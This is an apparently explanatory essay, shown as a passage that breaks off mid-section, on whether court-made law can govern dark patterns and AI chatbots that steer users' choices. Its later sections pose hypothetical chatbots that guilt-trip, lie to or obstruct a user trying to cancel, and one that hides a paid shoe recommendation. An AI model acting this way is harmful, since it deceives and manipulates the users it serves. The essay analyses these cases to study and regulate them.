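# Judge-Made Law on Manipulative Interfaces as a Model for Rules on AI Systems That Steer Users' Choices

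## Dark patterns, conversational AI and judge-made law

A dark pattern is an interface design that tricks, pressures or obstructs users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to end. Judge-made law, or decisional law, consists of the rules that courts create and revise by ruling on individual disputes. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries built much of the law of contract, fraud and personal injury this way. Some legal scholars, among them Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska, argue that courts can also draw the line between fair and wrongful interface design, and can do it better than legislatures. Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, raise the same question of where to draw the line, because people ask them what to buy, whom to believe and what to do, and the answers steer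 them. Steering here means any influence a system has on a user's choice, fair or unfair.

### Five types of dark pattern

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010. He collected examples in an online "Hall of Shame" and sorted them into about a dozen kinds. Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, found that his list mixed strategies with contexts and outcomes. They gathered 118 examples, most of them from social media, designers' blogs and the news, and sorted them into five types by the strategy behind the design.

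Nagging is the repeated interruption of what a user is trying to do. Instagram's app asked people to turn on notifications and offered only two buttons, "Not Now" and "OK", so users could not refuse permanently. Obstruction makes a task harder than necessary to discourage people from doing it. Stamps.com customers had to phone during business hours to close an account, and the company hid this requirement in its FAQ. Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that matters to the user. SportsDirect.com added an unrequested item to the customer's basket, and the customer could remove it only by leaving the checkout and returning to an earlier screen.

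Interface interference favors some options over others in how the screen presents them. The installer for an app named TuneUp recommended the "express" installation and showed the "custom" one in gray text, as if it were disabled, though users could still select it. Forced action requires users to do one thing before they can do another. When an update was waiting, Windows 10 users could not shut down or restart their computers without installing it.

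The scheme has held up fairly well. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026) still uses the five types, applying them to car touchscreens. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, merged ten academic and regulatory lists into one, moved nagging under forced action and added "social engineering", which includes countdown timers and claims of low stock. They consider the top-level types independent of the technology, so the types can appear in a voice interface as well as on a web page.

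Scholars disagree about what counts as a dark pattern. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions and found no common core. Eight of the 19 leave out the designer's role, and ten mention neither a benefit to the service nor a harm to the user. The name is also in dispute. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) prefers "deceptive patterns" and keeps the older term "anti-pattern" for design that is merely bad. For a court, the disagreement over intent matters most. In 2018 Gray and colleagues described designers who use their knowledge of psychology against the user, but the 2024 ontology covers designs that distort choice "regardless of the designer's intent". Yi and Li (2024), in *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation*, reviewed 65 studies and concluded that the concept's widening scope hinders regulation.

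"Dark pattern" is a design category, and many dark patterns are lawful. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, discusses a much-cited 2020 finding that 95% of 240 popular mobile apps contained at least one. That study counted any design that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user, which is far broader than what the law forbids, since merely annoying people is not an offense. Dickinson thinks the Instagram prompt is a borderline case, because its wording presents notifications as optional, but someone who sees it for the tenth time might reasonably conclude that the app requires them.

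### How a ruling becomes law

On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrolman in rural Montana followed Rudy Stanko's new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour. The road was dry and nearly empty. The state's statute required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions", but gave no number. Two successive juries convicted Stanko, and he appealed.

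The judgment that followed, the Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), has the five parts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists for a typical common-law decision. The court recites the facts, identifies a disputed question of law (whether the statute was too vague to give drivers fair notice), gives its reasoning, rules that the speed provision is void, and reverses Stanko's conviction. The ruling on the disputed question is the holding, which later courts must follow. The judges' other remarks are *obiter dicta*, which may persuade later courts but do not bind them. The court's comment that Montana could still prosecute dangerous drivers for recklessness appears to be *dicta*, since nobody had accused Stanko of endangering anyone.

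One week later, in *State v. Leuchtman*, the Montana Supreme Court (1998) reversed another speeding conviction. It quoted its holding in *Stanko* and did not argue the point again. This is the simplest form of precedent, in which an earlier ruling settles a later case because the two are alike in the respects that matter. Most lawsuits never produce a precedent, because the parties disagree only about what happened and the court has no question of law to answer.

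Common-law courts hold to precedent more firmly than people hold to their own past decisions. A court that considers a binding ruling mistaken must still follow it, unless it can distinguish the case or has the power to overrule. Suppose a court rules that a shop must refund a customer if it put an item in the customer's basket without being asked and charged for it. In a later case, the shop did the same but also displayed the item on a full page and made the customer confirm it. The later court may distinguish the first case by holding that the customer owes the money where the shop obtained such a confirmation. This narrows the precedent but leaves it in force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal limits on distinguishing: the new ruling must keep every factor in the old one and add to them, and it must be consistent with the result the earlier court reached.

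A court extends a precedent by analogy, and how far it can go depends on how abstractly it reads the earlier ruling. In the classic example, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable. That ruling could be read as covering ginger beer, drinks, or any article that can injure people if its maker is careless. The basket ruling could likewise be read as covering only online baskets or any charge that a customer did not ask for. The broader reading would apply to a chatbot that books a hotel room and adds an unrequested second night.

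Overruling is a drastic step in which a court with the power to do so declares an earlier decision wrong and strips it of binding force. Courts usually overrule their own decisions only when they find them clearly wrong, which requires more than ordinary disagreement. The change normally applies to past as well as future conduct, so a company that designed its product around the old ruling may lose protection for what it has already done.

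Whether one court's decision binds another depends on rank and territory. A court's holding binds the courts below it but not those above it. A federal appeals court binds the federal trial courts in its circuit, the group of states it covers, and most appeals courts also follow their own earlier decisions. Courts may consider a ruling from another state or circuit but need not follow it. Even a large settlement sets no precedent. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, settled federal charges in 2022 that its interface had led players, many of them children, into purchases they did not intend, so no judge had to decide whether the design was unlawful.

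State law matters here because contract, fraud and liability for injuries are mainly state subjects in the United States. Each state's highest court is the final authority on that state's law. Federal courts hear many such disputes, often because the parties come from different states, but they have had to apply state law since the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*. If the state's highest court has not decided an issue, the federal judge must predict how it would rule. A developer that offers one chatbot across the country could therefore, in principle, be subject to fifty different rules on the same issue.

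### Common law, broad statutes and detailed legislation

A judge ruling on a dark pattern may draw on any of three sources of law, which allow very different degrees of discretion.

Common-law doctrine is judge-made in the strict sense that courts, rather than legislatures, developed it by deciding disputes. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) traces these disputes in the English reports back to fifteenth-century quarrels over undelivered wool and spoiled wine. The common law includes fraud and most of contract law. A state's highest court can revise these doctrines on its own authority, though a legislature can displace them by statute.

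Other rulings interpret a broadly worded statute. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", and the states have similar laws. The Federal Trade Commission, a federal consumer protection agency, enforces the Act, and Congress left the agency and the courts to work out what the phrase covers. They consider a design deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, whether or not anyone meant it to. Dickinson gives the example of a company that tests two layouts and finds that swapping the "yes" and "no" buttons brings in more subscribers. The increase comes from confusion, though perhaps nobody at the company realized it. Common-law fraud requires an intent to deceive, so the design might violate the statute without being a fraud. Courts develop these interpretations case by case, much as they develop common law, but they must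 stay within the statute's wording, which the legislature can change.

Detailed legislation and regulation leave judges the least to do. Usury laws, an old example, cap the interest rate on a loan, so a court only has to compare two numbers. Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act is less exact. It bars interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or that otherwise distort or impair their free and informed decisions. This wording is so broad that it leaves courts and regulators nearly as much to settle as the American phrase "deceptive acts or practices" does. Dickinson objects that Article 25 could prohibit truthful offers that are merely very persuasive.

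### Rules and standards

The Montana speed law failed because the legislature had written a standard where the court thought drivers needed a rule. A rule specifies the forbidden conduct in advance, such as driving faster than 80 miles an hour. A standard, such as "reasonable and proper", leaves judges and juries to decide case by case what is forbidden. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) treats the difference as entirely one of timing, and as a matter of degree. A rule might list the substances that a factory may not release into the water supply, whereas a standard would forbid releasing "hazardous" ones and leave a court to decide afterward which substances were hazardous.

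Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work for people to interpret before they act and for courts to apply afterward. The hearing in *Stanko* shows how the work of interpreting a standard fell to drivers and police officers. A judge asked Montana's attorney general at what speed the driver of a sound new car, on a clear day and a dry, empty road, could be sure of obeying the law. He answered that it depended. The judge asked, "So I just don't know?" and the attorney general agreed. About 190 officers were on the road, each enforcing the statute by their own judgment, with no guidelines on what speed violated it.

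The court objected that this gave drivers no fair notice and left a question of public policy to police, judges and juries. Anyone who wants courts to decide which interface designs are fair has to answer that objection. It has less force in most disputes over design, because the court was applying a test for criminal statutes, and American courts tolerate more vagueness where the penalty is civil, as it usually is in these disputes. A standard can also become less vague as courts publish rulings that apply it. Kaplow treats a law as more rule-like the more advance guidance people actually have, whatever its wording, and published rulings provide such guidance.

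Legislatures can also combine rules and standards. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (2023), the limit on interstate highways outside larger urban areas is 80 miles an hour, and drivers below it must still go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions. A law on subscriptions could take the same form. A rule that customers must be able to cancel in two clicks is easy to check, but a company could easily evade it, for example by putting the first click in tiny type at the foot of a page. A ban on "unreasonable obstacles" to canceling would cover the tiny type, but an honest designer wouldn't know whether it allowed a third click. Kaplow doubts that a standard must draw finer distinctions than a rule just because a court may consider everything, since courts have limited time, litigants have limited money, and many safety regulations draw finer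 distinctions than a jury would.

### From a screen to a conversation

In the examples so far, a company designs a screen and large numbers of people see much the same one. A screenshot preserves it for a judge, who can ask how a reasonable user would have understood it. A chatbot composes each message anew, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers, and no single transcript can represent the rest. It adapts to the user's wording and worries and, in some products, to details from earlier conversations. It also changes with each version of the underlying AI model, which the developer may alter or withdraw while a lawsuit over it is still under way. The difference from websites is one of degree, since online shops already test and personalize their pages. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that enforcement agencies would face an "impossible burden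 of proof" if they had to show how "machine-created, micro-targeted" deception misled a given consumer. Chatbots add to that difficulty, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how strongly chatbots steer users.

To apply a precedent, a court must decide whether the case before it matches the earlier one in the respects that matter. It can usually do so when the dispute is about a bottle, a basket or a button. Conversational AI makes the comparison harder because a system's answers vary from one conversation to the next, and the system may no longer exist by the time the court rules. It is an open question whether courts, deciding one dispute at a time, can draw and revise a workable line between fair and wrongful steering by such systems.

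## The argument that courts should draw the line

In *Privately Policing Dark Patterns*, Dickinson (2023) proposed using private lawsuits under state law to define dark patterns and track them as they change. Legislators around the country were writing new laws against dark patterns, but he thought this was difficult because persuasion is hard to tell apart from deception and designers keep changing their techniques. He argued that judges could respond quickly to new techniques and draw the line between persuasion and deception flexibly. He also expected their rulings to help state and federal regulators by identifying early the designs that most undermine users' autonomy.

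The plaintiffs would be customers whom a design had tricked or coerced. Only the Federal Trade Commission can enforce the FTC Act, but customers can sue for fraud or breach of contract, or under a state consumer-protection statute. In *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, Dickinson (2024) argues for relying on private plaintiffs because the Commission has the resources to pursue only a few dozen reports of online fraud a year. It received 358,882 in 2023, up from 181,297 in 2019. Private lawyers are far more numerous, and the people who lost money usually know most about how it happened.

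### Five premises

Dickinson does not lay out his argument in numbered steps. A reconstruction from the 2023 proposal and his later articles has five premises:

1. No list of forbidden designs, written in advance, can fix the line between fair and wrongful design.
2. Existing legal doctrines, such as fraud, already reach new techniques.
3. Courts can refine the line case by case, with the facts of each dispute in front of them.
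4. Enough disputes reach a reasoned ruling, and reach it in time to matter.
5. A ruling on one design guides courts, companies and regulators on the next.

The following sections test these premises against legal doctrine, rulings on website design and the first lawsuits over chatbots. Dickinson himself questions whether enough disputes reach a ruling, since much of his 2024 article concerns online schemes that escape private lawsuits.

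Dickinson's main example of a list that failed comes from drug law. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 names the chemicals it restricts. Underground chemists began selling unlisted variants with the same effects, and regulators could not add new names fast enough. In 1986 Congress passed the Analogue Act, which covers any substance "substantially similar" in structure and effect to the most dangerous listed ones. Dickinson thinks a list of deceptive techniques would fail sooner, because sales offers and contract wording are easier to vary than molecules.

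A list can also restrict too much. The DETOUR Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would have required large online companies to get each user's express consent before dividing users into groups for research. Companies do this for A/B testing, in which they show different versions of a screen to different people and compare the results. The bill would have hindered a company looking for the most misleading layout, but it would also have hindered Google in testing whether a new Gmail feature irritates people. Dickinson does accept a narrow ban on a practice with few good uses. He approves of the Commission's rules on negative-option marketing, in which customers must opt out of a purchase instead of opting in.

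Existing doctrines can cover a new technique if they depend on what a company did and not on the tool it used. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT's false statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Drawing on Eugene Volokh, Dickinson argues that American defamation law could handle such a case without amendment. The law requires that the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, usually by being at least careless, but it has never required a human author. In 1983 a Georgia court accepted that a telephone company could be liable for libel after its phone book printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". On the same reasoning, a chatbot's developer would be liable if a defective design produced the false statement, or if the developer learned of the statement and kept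 publishing it.

Defamation is a favorable example for his argument because it involves a plain falsehood. Existing doctrine is harder to apply to a chatbot that talks its user into a purchase without saying anything false.

Dickinson relies on negligence law to support the claim that courts can refine the line as they go. To list every careless act, a legislature would have to imagine them all beforehand, whereas a court only has to decide whether a particular defendant took the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. As rulings accumulate, trends appear and become established as precedents. The Commission's enforcement cases also form a body of decisions, but he considers it thinner and slower to develop than court rulings could be, because the agency brings so few cases. Private lawsuits would have the same problem if few of them ended in a ruling.

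### The case against laws for particular technologies

The 2026 article is broader than the original proposal. In it, Dickinson opposes most statutes and regulations that target a particular technology, such as dark patterns, deepfakes or generative AI, and argues that people have always turned to such laws too early.

Elevators are one of Dickinson's historical examples. In 1857 a New York department store installed the first passenger elevator, then removed it because customers refused to use it. When accidents happened, courts applied the ordinary duty to take reasonable care, while legislatures passed detailed laws. In many states nobody under 18 could operate an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson rightly finds some of these laws comical. But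 one of his footnotes records that other elevator statutes of the time required safety clutches and automatic doors, and those requirements seem reasonable.

Dickinson's theoretical objection, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that lawmakers know too little. To write a good law on self-driving cars, legislators would need to understand the sensors and software, and also know how much risk people in different places will accept and how much safety they would trade for convenience. Knowledge of these preferences is scattered among millions of people, and some of it doesn't exist until a person has to choose. Dickinson, who had recently bought a house, says that no one, including him, knew how much fire insurance he would buy until he decided. He applies the point to dark patterns, arguing that no one knows whether the gains from new laws outweigh the loss of designs that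 companies never try for fear of breaking the law.

Lawmakers who lack knowledge have to ask the industry for it. This makes regulatory capture more likely, in which the companies a law is supposed to restrain shape it for their own benefit. Dickinson's case study is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which the state legislature passed in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative funded by a wealthy real estate developer. The legislature relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders, and large firms could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones. Dickinson concedes that the Act expanded users' rights and that other states used it as a model, so capture seems to have weakened the law without making it useless.

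Dickinson adds that rulemaking is slow. Federal agencies must complete layers of analysis and review before issuing a rule, and they draft it expecting a lawsuit. A rule against one form of digital deception may be useless by the time it takes effect. He also cites the Copyright Act of 1976, which Congress tried to write in technology-neutral terms but which still ran into unforeseen disputes over home video recorders and streaming. That example fits his argument awkwardly, because Congress had attempted roughly what he recommends.

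### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Dickinson gives most space to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers. Among other things, the Act made it a crime to obtain data by "exceeding authorized access" to certain computers, at first mainly the government's. Amendments in the 1990s extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet and let private parties sue under it. By then ordinary employees were using computers at work, usually under a written policy on permitted uses. On a broad reading of the Act, an employee who checked personal email against company policy committed a federal offense. Employers began to use the Act in workplace disputes, and prosecutors could choose whom to charge from among an enormous number of people.

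The Supreme Court settled the question in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had looked up a license plate in a database for personal reasons, which his department's policy prohibited. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the Act, because a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information that is off limits to them, not by using permitted information for a bad purpose.

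Dickinson presents this history as a warning about legislation, but much of it also counts against his proposal to let courts draw the line. The trouble came from a vague phrase that judges had to interpret case by case. Private plaintiffs, on whom he wants to rely for dark patterns, helped stretch the phrase well beyond hacking. Federal appeals courts disagreed about its meaning for years. The courts did eventually correct the problem, which Congress had not done, but only 35 years after the statute passed.

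### What judges know and when companies find out

Judges lack technical knowledge too. In a footnote, Dickinson cites the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who argues that judges' unfamiliarity with new technology may impair their decisions about which evidence to admit. The footnote also quotes Richard Posner's 1969 view that courts should have no special difficulty with claims of fraud. Dickinson mainly answers that a judge needs to understand only one dispute at a time, and that both sides have every reason to supply the facts.

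This answer works well for deciding who wins a case, but less well for setting precedent. A court whose ruling binds later cases makes a rule for companies and users who are not in the courtroom, and it faces a version of the problem Hayek described. A court that holds a cancellation screen unlawful has heard from one customer who disliked the screen and one company that profited from it, but probably not from customers who found it useful or small firms that copied it.

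Legislatures can at least invite such people to speak, though they may not learn much from them. In *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*, Hurwitz (2020) draws on his testimony about dark patterns before a House subcommittee. Each member had five minutes for statements or questions, and he came away thinking that such hearings are meant as performance and that Congress has better ways to learn about a subject.

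Courts are harder to lobby than legislatures, which gives Dickinson's argument about capture some force. But a large company can still influence precedent by settling the cases it expects to lose and fighting the ones it expects to win, so that the published rulings tend to favor it.

A more serious difficulty is that a company finds out whether its design was lawful only after people have used it, and may then owe money for conduct that no court had condemned. Dickinson accepts that case-by-case law gives companies less certainty, but argues that they lose little because detailed rules would not make them secure either. A company that obeyed a precise rule on countdown timers could still face a claim under the Federal Trade Commission Act, any of fifty state statutes or the common law of fraud.

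He draws a comparison with carmakers, who complied with federal safety rules but were still sued under state product liability law. They argued that the federal rules should displace those claims. The Supreme Court accepted that argument in a 2000 case about airbags but rejected it in a 2011 case about seatbelts. The airbag case suggests a way around Dickinson's point. Nobody can write a law that lists every form of deception, but a legislature could approve one particular cancellation screen and protect any company that used it from further claims.

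Dickinson also objects that the new dark-pattern laws are vague. He asks whether a ban on designs that impair users' choices would cover Netflix's autoplay or the language app Duolingo's reminders, and predicts that designers will be cautious because nobody can tell them. An unclear judge-made standard would have the same effect. Yet in *Dark patterns on the web are designed to manipulate you*, an article for general readers, Dickinson defends the blurred line between persuasion and deception, saying that "the fuzziness is not a mistake". The two positions are compatible if the older deception standard is much less vague in practice. There is some reason to think it is, because courts and the Commission have been deciding for decades what misleads a reasonable consumer, while there are still few rulings on what impairs a user's autonomy.

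A statute can also be a broad standard, as the Analogue Act and the federal ban on deceptive practices are. Dickinson agrees, and he considers both the common law and broad "common law statutes" good ways to govern new technology. He therefore objects to narrowly written laws rather than to legislatures in general. His private plaintiffs would also depend on broad statutes, since common-law fraud generally does not cover a confusing screen that nobody designed in bad faith.

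### Responding quickly without chasing technology

In 2023 Dickinson recommended judge-made law because it can respond quickly to new techniques, but wrote in 2026 that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". These statements appear to conflict, since a court that keeps up with each new dark pattern is in some sense chasing technology.

Judge-made law can be both stable and adaptable if its principle stays the same and only the application changes. Dickinson describes the basic principle of consumer law as constant over centuries, with sellers required to deal honestly and buyers to look out for their own interests. A countdown timer for a sale that never ends is a new form of an old lie, so a court can hold it deceptive as soon as a case arrives, without changing the law. The 2026 article calls this the "static conception" of the common law, a phrase from the legal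 scholar Richard Epstein, and adds that static does not mean stagnant.

The reconciliation works well for outright deception but is less convincing for the law on dangerous products, where the principles themselves have changed. In 1895 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. Courts later stopped requiring a contract, and British courts did so in a case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. From the middle of the twentieth century, American courts went further and made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, then partly restored the need for such proof for design defects.

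Dickinson recounts much of this history himself. He sets out several options for accidents in which nobody can trace an AI system's error to a human mistake. Courts could leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance. They could presume carelessness and require the company to disprove it, or hold the company liable even if it was careful. Or they could adopt legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone, human or machine, who does the same task. Dickinson regards this variety as a strength of existing law. But a judge who picks one of these options is deciding whether a careful company must pay for an accident, which is a choice of principle that stable principles cannot settle.

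An economic model that Dickinson cites in support of case law points to a similar limit. Giacomo Ponzetto and Patricio Fernandez found that rulings by judges with differing views, each partly bound by precedent, converge over time on more efficient and predictable rules. They concluded that case law is the best system when the efficient rule does not change. "Do not lie to customers" is probably such a rule. A rule on how hard a chatbot may push a lonely or confused user might have to change as chatbots become more persuasive, and the model would then be a weaker argument for preferring courts.

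Stable principles also do not make courts fast. A judge can apply an old rule to a new design immediately, but somebody must first bring the case and pursue it to a ruling. The 2026 article is more modest on this point than the 2023 proposal. Dickinson now describes legal adaptation as often slow but effective, and says that courts will typically respond sooner than Congress or the agencies. That claim is easier to defend because Congress acts slowly, but it gives up part of the original proposal's appeal, the prospect that rulings would identify harmful designs early enough to help regulators.

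### Hurwitz's more cautious version

Hurwitz, then also at the University of Nebraska, took a related position three years before Dickinson's proposal. He argues that the worst dark patterns almost certainly violate existing consumer-protection law, and that regulators should enforce that law before anyone writes broader rules. Beyond that, he would let the market and professional designers keep improving their practices while Congress and regulators monitor them.

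His reason is that design is difficult. Every design influences behavior, sometimes unintentionally, and the effect on users may be bad, good or unclear. For example, an office with good food and other comforts makes employees happier and also keeps them at work longer. A rule against harmful influence would make designers more hesitant about all their choices, including the ones that help people.

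Hurwitz and Dickinson differ mainly on who should enforce the law. Hurwitz relies on the existing authority of regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, while Dickinson wants private plaintiffs to bring many of the cases. Hurwitz's approach doesn't need many private lawsuits, because an agency can choose the cases that matter most. But it depends on agencies that, as Dickinson documents, are short of staff and money. They also differ somewhat on borderline cases. Hurwitz accepts that some dark patterns may break no existing law and would mostly leave those to the market. Dickinson, writing in 2023, hoped that courts would define the legal boundary as techniques changed.

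Dickinson's later work is closer to Hurwitz's. He treats a preselected box for marketing emails as an annoyance that customers can punish by going elsewhere, and reserves the law for designs that confuse or mislead users or contain lies. In his article for general readers, he adds coercive obstacles, such as those that keep people from canceling, and compares lawful designs to a car salesperson who keeps bringing the conversation back to the more expensive model. The law does not forbid a sales pitch for being effective. A chatbot that keeps steering a customer this way might be no different from the salesperson, or it might be exploiting what it has learned about the customer's weaknesses, and a court would need some way to tell which.

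## Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Suppose a woman pays a monthly fee for a companion chatbot, an AI system designed to keep people company, and one evening she tells it that she wants to cancel. It might reply in any of these ways:

- Reply A: The chatbot truthfully lists what she will lose, such as voice calls and a discount that new customers no longer get.
- Reply B: The chatbot tells her that it will be hurt if she leaves, and keeps her talking.
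- Reply C: The chatbot falsely tells her that the company will erase her saved chats tonight.
- Reply D: The chatbot will not pass on her request until she answers twelve questions.

All four of the chatbot's replies steer her away from canceling, but neither "persuasion" nor "coercion" describes B or C. B is manipulation, because she may know all the facts and still stay out of guilt. C is deception, because she is free to decide but has false information. Most disputes over interface design concern manipulation and deception. Of the five types of dark pattern, sneaking and interface interference mislead people or exploit their inattention, and nagging wears them down. Only obstruction and forced action resemble coercion.

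Dickinson's first premise is that no list written in advance can separate fair design from wrongful design. Whether he is right depends on which kind of influence the list is meant to cover.

### Four kinds of influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, start from the idea that one can influence a person's decision by changing her options or by changing how she understands them. They imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. If she points out that shoppers stay out later in summer, or offers overtime pay, she is using persuasion. Persuasion means openly giving people reasons or incentives that they can weigh and reject. Reply A and an offer of a month at half price are both persuasion.

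If the manager threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she is using coercion, which leaves people only one acceptable option. Coerced people still think clearly and can explain afterward why they gave in.

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, while lying means asserting something false whether or not anyone believes it. If the woman knows that the company keeps chats for a year, reply C is a lie that deceives nobody, but if she believes the reply, the chatbot has deceived her.

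Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making", usually by exploiting some weakness in how the person decides. Nearly all deception counts as manipulation on this definition, but a manipulator can also use the truth. In one of their examples, someone losing an argument with a partner casually mentions something unrelated that the partner still feels guilty about. Other philosophers deny that the influence must be hidden. A broader definition leaves that question open and describes manipulation as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's weak points in deciding, with or without a false statement.

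### Coercion and the twelve questions

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer based his account of coercion on how American and other common-law courts reason about contracts, blackmail, plea bargains and consent to searches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, his 1987 book is still the starting point for work in the field. His test requires that the person making a demand indicate that he will make the other person worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, and that she have no reasonable choice but to give in.

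The words "ought to be" in the first part set a moral baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a proposal is an offer or a threat. Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, since refusing leaves the slave no worse off than on any other day, but it is a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Wertheimer uses the moral baseline, and often asks what the person has a right to.

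In reply D, the woman must answer twelve questions or keep paying. Even if the company has required the questions for years, that is no defense under Wertheimer's test. If she is entitled to cancel simply by asking, having to keep paying leaves her worse off than she ought to be. If the chat is also the only way to cancel, she has no reasonable choice but to answer, and the company has coerced her.

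The company has not coerced the customer into staying, however, because answering the questions is a reasonable way out. If the questions never ended, she would not have that way out, and the company would be coercing her. If she gives up at the seventh question and keeps paying, the company has worn her down, which is closer to manipulation.

Most philosophers think that only threats can coerce, not offers. David Zimmerman disagreed, and considered it coercive for an employer to offer starving people on an island a pittance for their work while preventing them from building boats to leave. A company that hides the cancel button and then offers the customer a half-price month looks similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the employer coerces people by blocking the boats, not by making the offer. A court that took this view would examine how hard it was to cancel and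 could ignore how tempting the discount was.

### Disagreement over reply B

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as pressure, as trickery, or as influence that bypasses reason. The three groups differ on whether reply B counts as manipulation.

B is a clear case of manipulation if non-coercive pressure is enough. In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who lets a patient know he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms. Faden, Beauchamp and King called this manipulation because the patient could refuse but would find it awkward and difficult. The woman with the chatbot is in much the same position.

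Trickery accounts require that the influence produce something faulty, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Guilt about ending a subscription seems misplaced, so B probably qualifies, though someone who thinks a chatbot might have feelings could disagree. If the chatbot has no feelings and the woman comes to believe that it does, B also deceives her.

Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts an influence as manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage" people's ability to reflect and deliberate. B appeals to guilt more than to reflection, so it probably meets this definition too. But Susser and colleagues object that the word "sufficiently" contains an unstated value judgment about how much reflection one person owes another.

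Their own definition gives the most surprising result, that an open guilt trip is not manipulation. They compare it to friends parading fine martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink. If she knows what they are doing and drinks anyway, she has acted for a bad reason, but the decision was hers. If she cannot resist, they have coerced her. By this reasoning, B is not manipulation, provided the woman understands why the chatbot is pleading with her.

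She may not understand it. Susser and colleagues also count an influence as hidden if it violates assumptions people can normally rely on. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a cigarette pack assume health officials want them to quit. If they learned that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print it, hoping smokers would drink instead, they would rightly feel manipulated. The woman may assume the chatbot is expressing affection. If the company chose the line because it keeps people paying, the purpose is hidden, so B is manipulation after all.

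Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In one counterexample, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, even though his tactic is obvious. In another, a marketing expert sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but begins to doubt her decision not to plan on children.

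Counterexamples of this kind persuade only people who share the intuition, so Klenk adds a second argument. If manipulation must be hidden, an attempt that the victim sees through is not manipulation, so whether she has been manipulated depends on how alert she was. In court, this requirement would help the defendant, because a customer who testified that she saw through the chatbot's pleading and stayed anyway would lose.

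Susser and colleagues partly avoid this result. They focus on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, because they say that proving manipulation in a particular case requires evidence about the victim's mind that may be impossible to get. A court could condemn such a practice even if one alert customer noticed it. But the court still could not condemn a tactic like the father's, which works in the open.

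Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do something and doesn't care whether his method shows her reasons she has to do it. Klenk applies this to push notifications in the meditation app Headspace. The notifications are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users reasons to meditate, but they are if the designers would have chosen them to keep people using the app even if they didn't show such reasons.

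On this account B is almost certainly manipulation, but A might be as well, if the company used a truthful list only because it retained the most customers. Klenk accepts that his definition covers many ordinary sales, and he does not think manipulation is always wrong. His definition is therefore too broad to use for deciding who should pay damages. His question about why a company chose a design is still useful, because emails and test results can help answer it.

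### Three harder cases

A user asks a chatbot to recommend running shoes, and it praises a pair whose maker pays for recommendations. Everything it tells him is true, but it doesn't mention the payment or a cheaper pair that would suit him better. This is not persuasion in the full sense, because he cannot weigh the omitted facts. Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation, because the purpose is hidden. It may also be deception, because people who ask for a recommendation normally assume the answer is impartial. If the chatbot discloses the payment, the influence is no longer hidden and the recommendation resembles an ordinary advertisement, though it might still be manipulative on Klenk's account.

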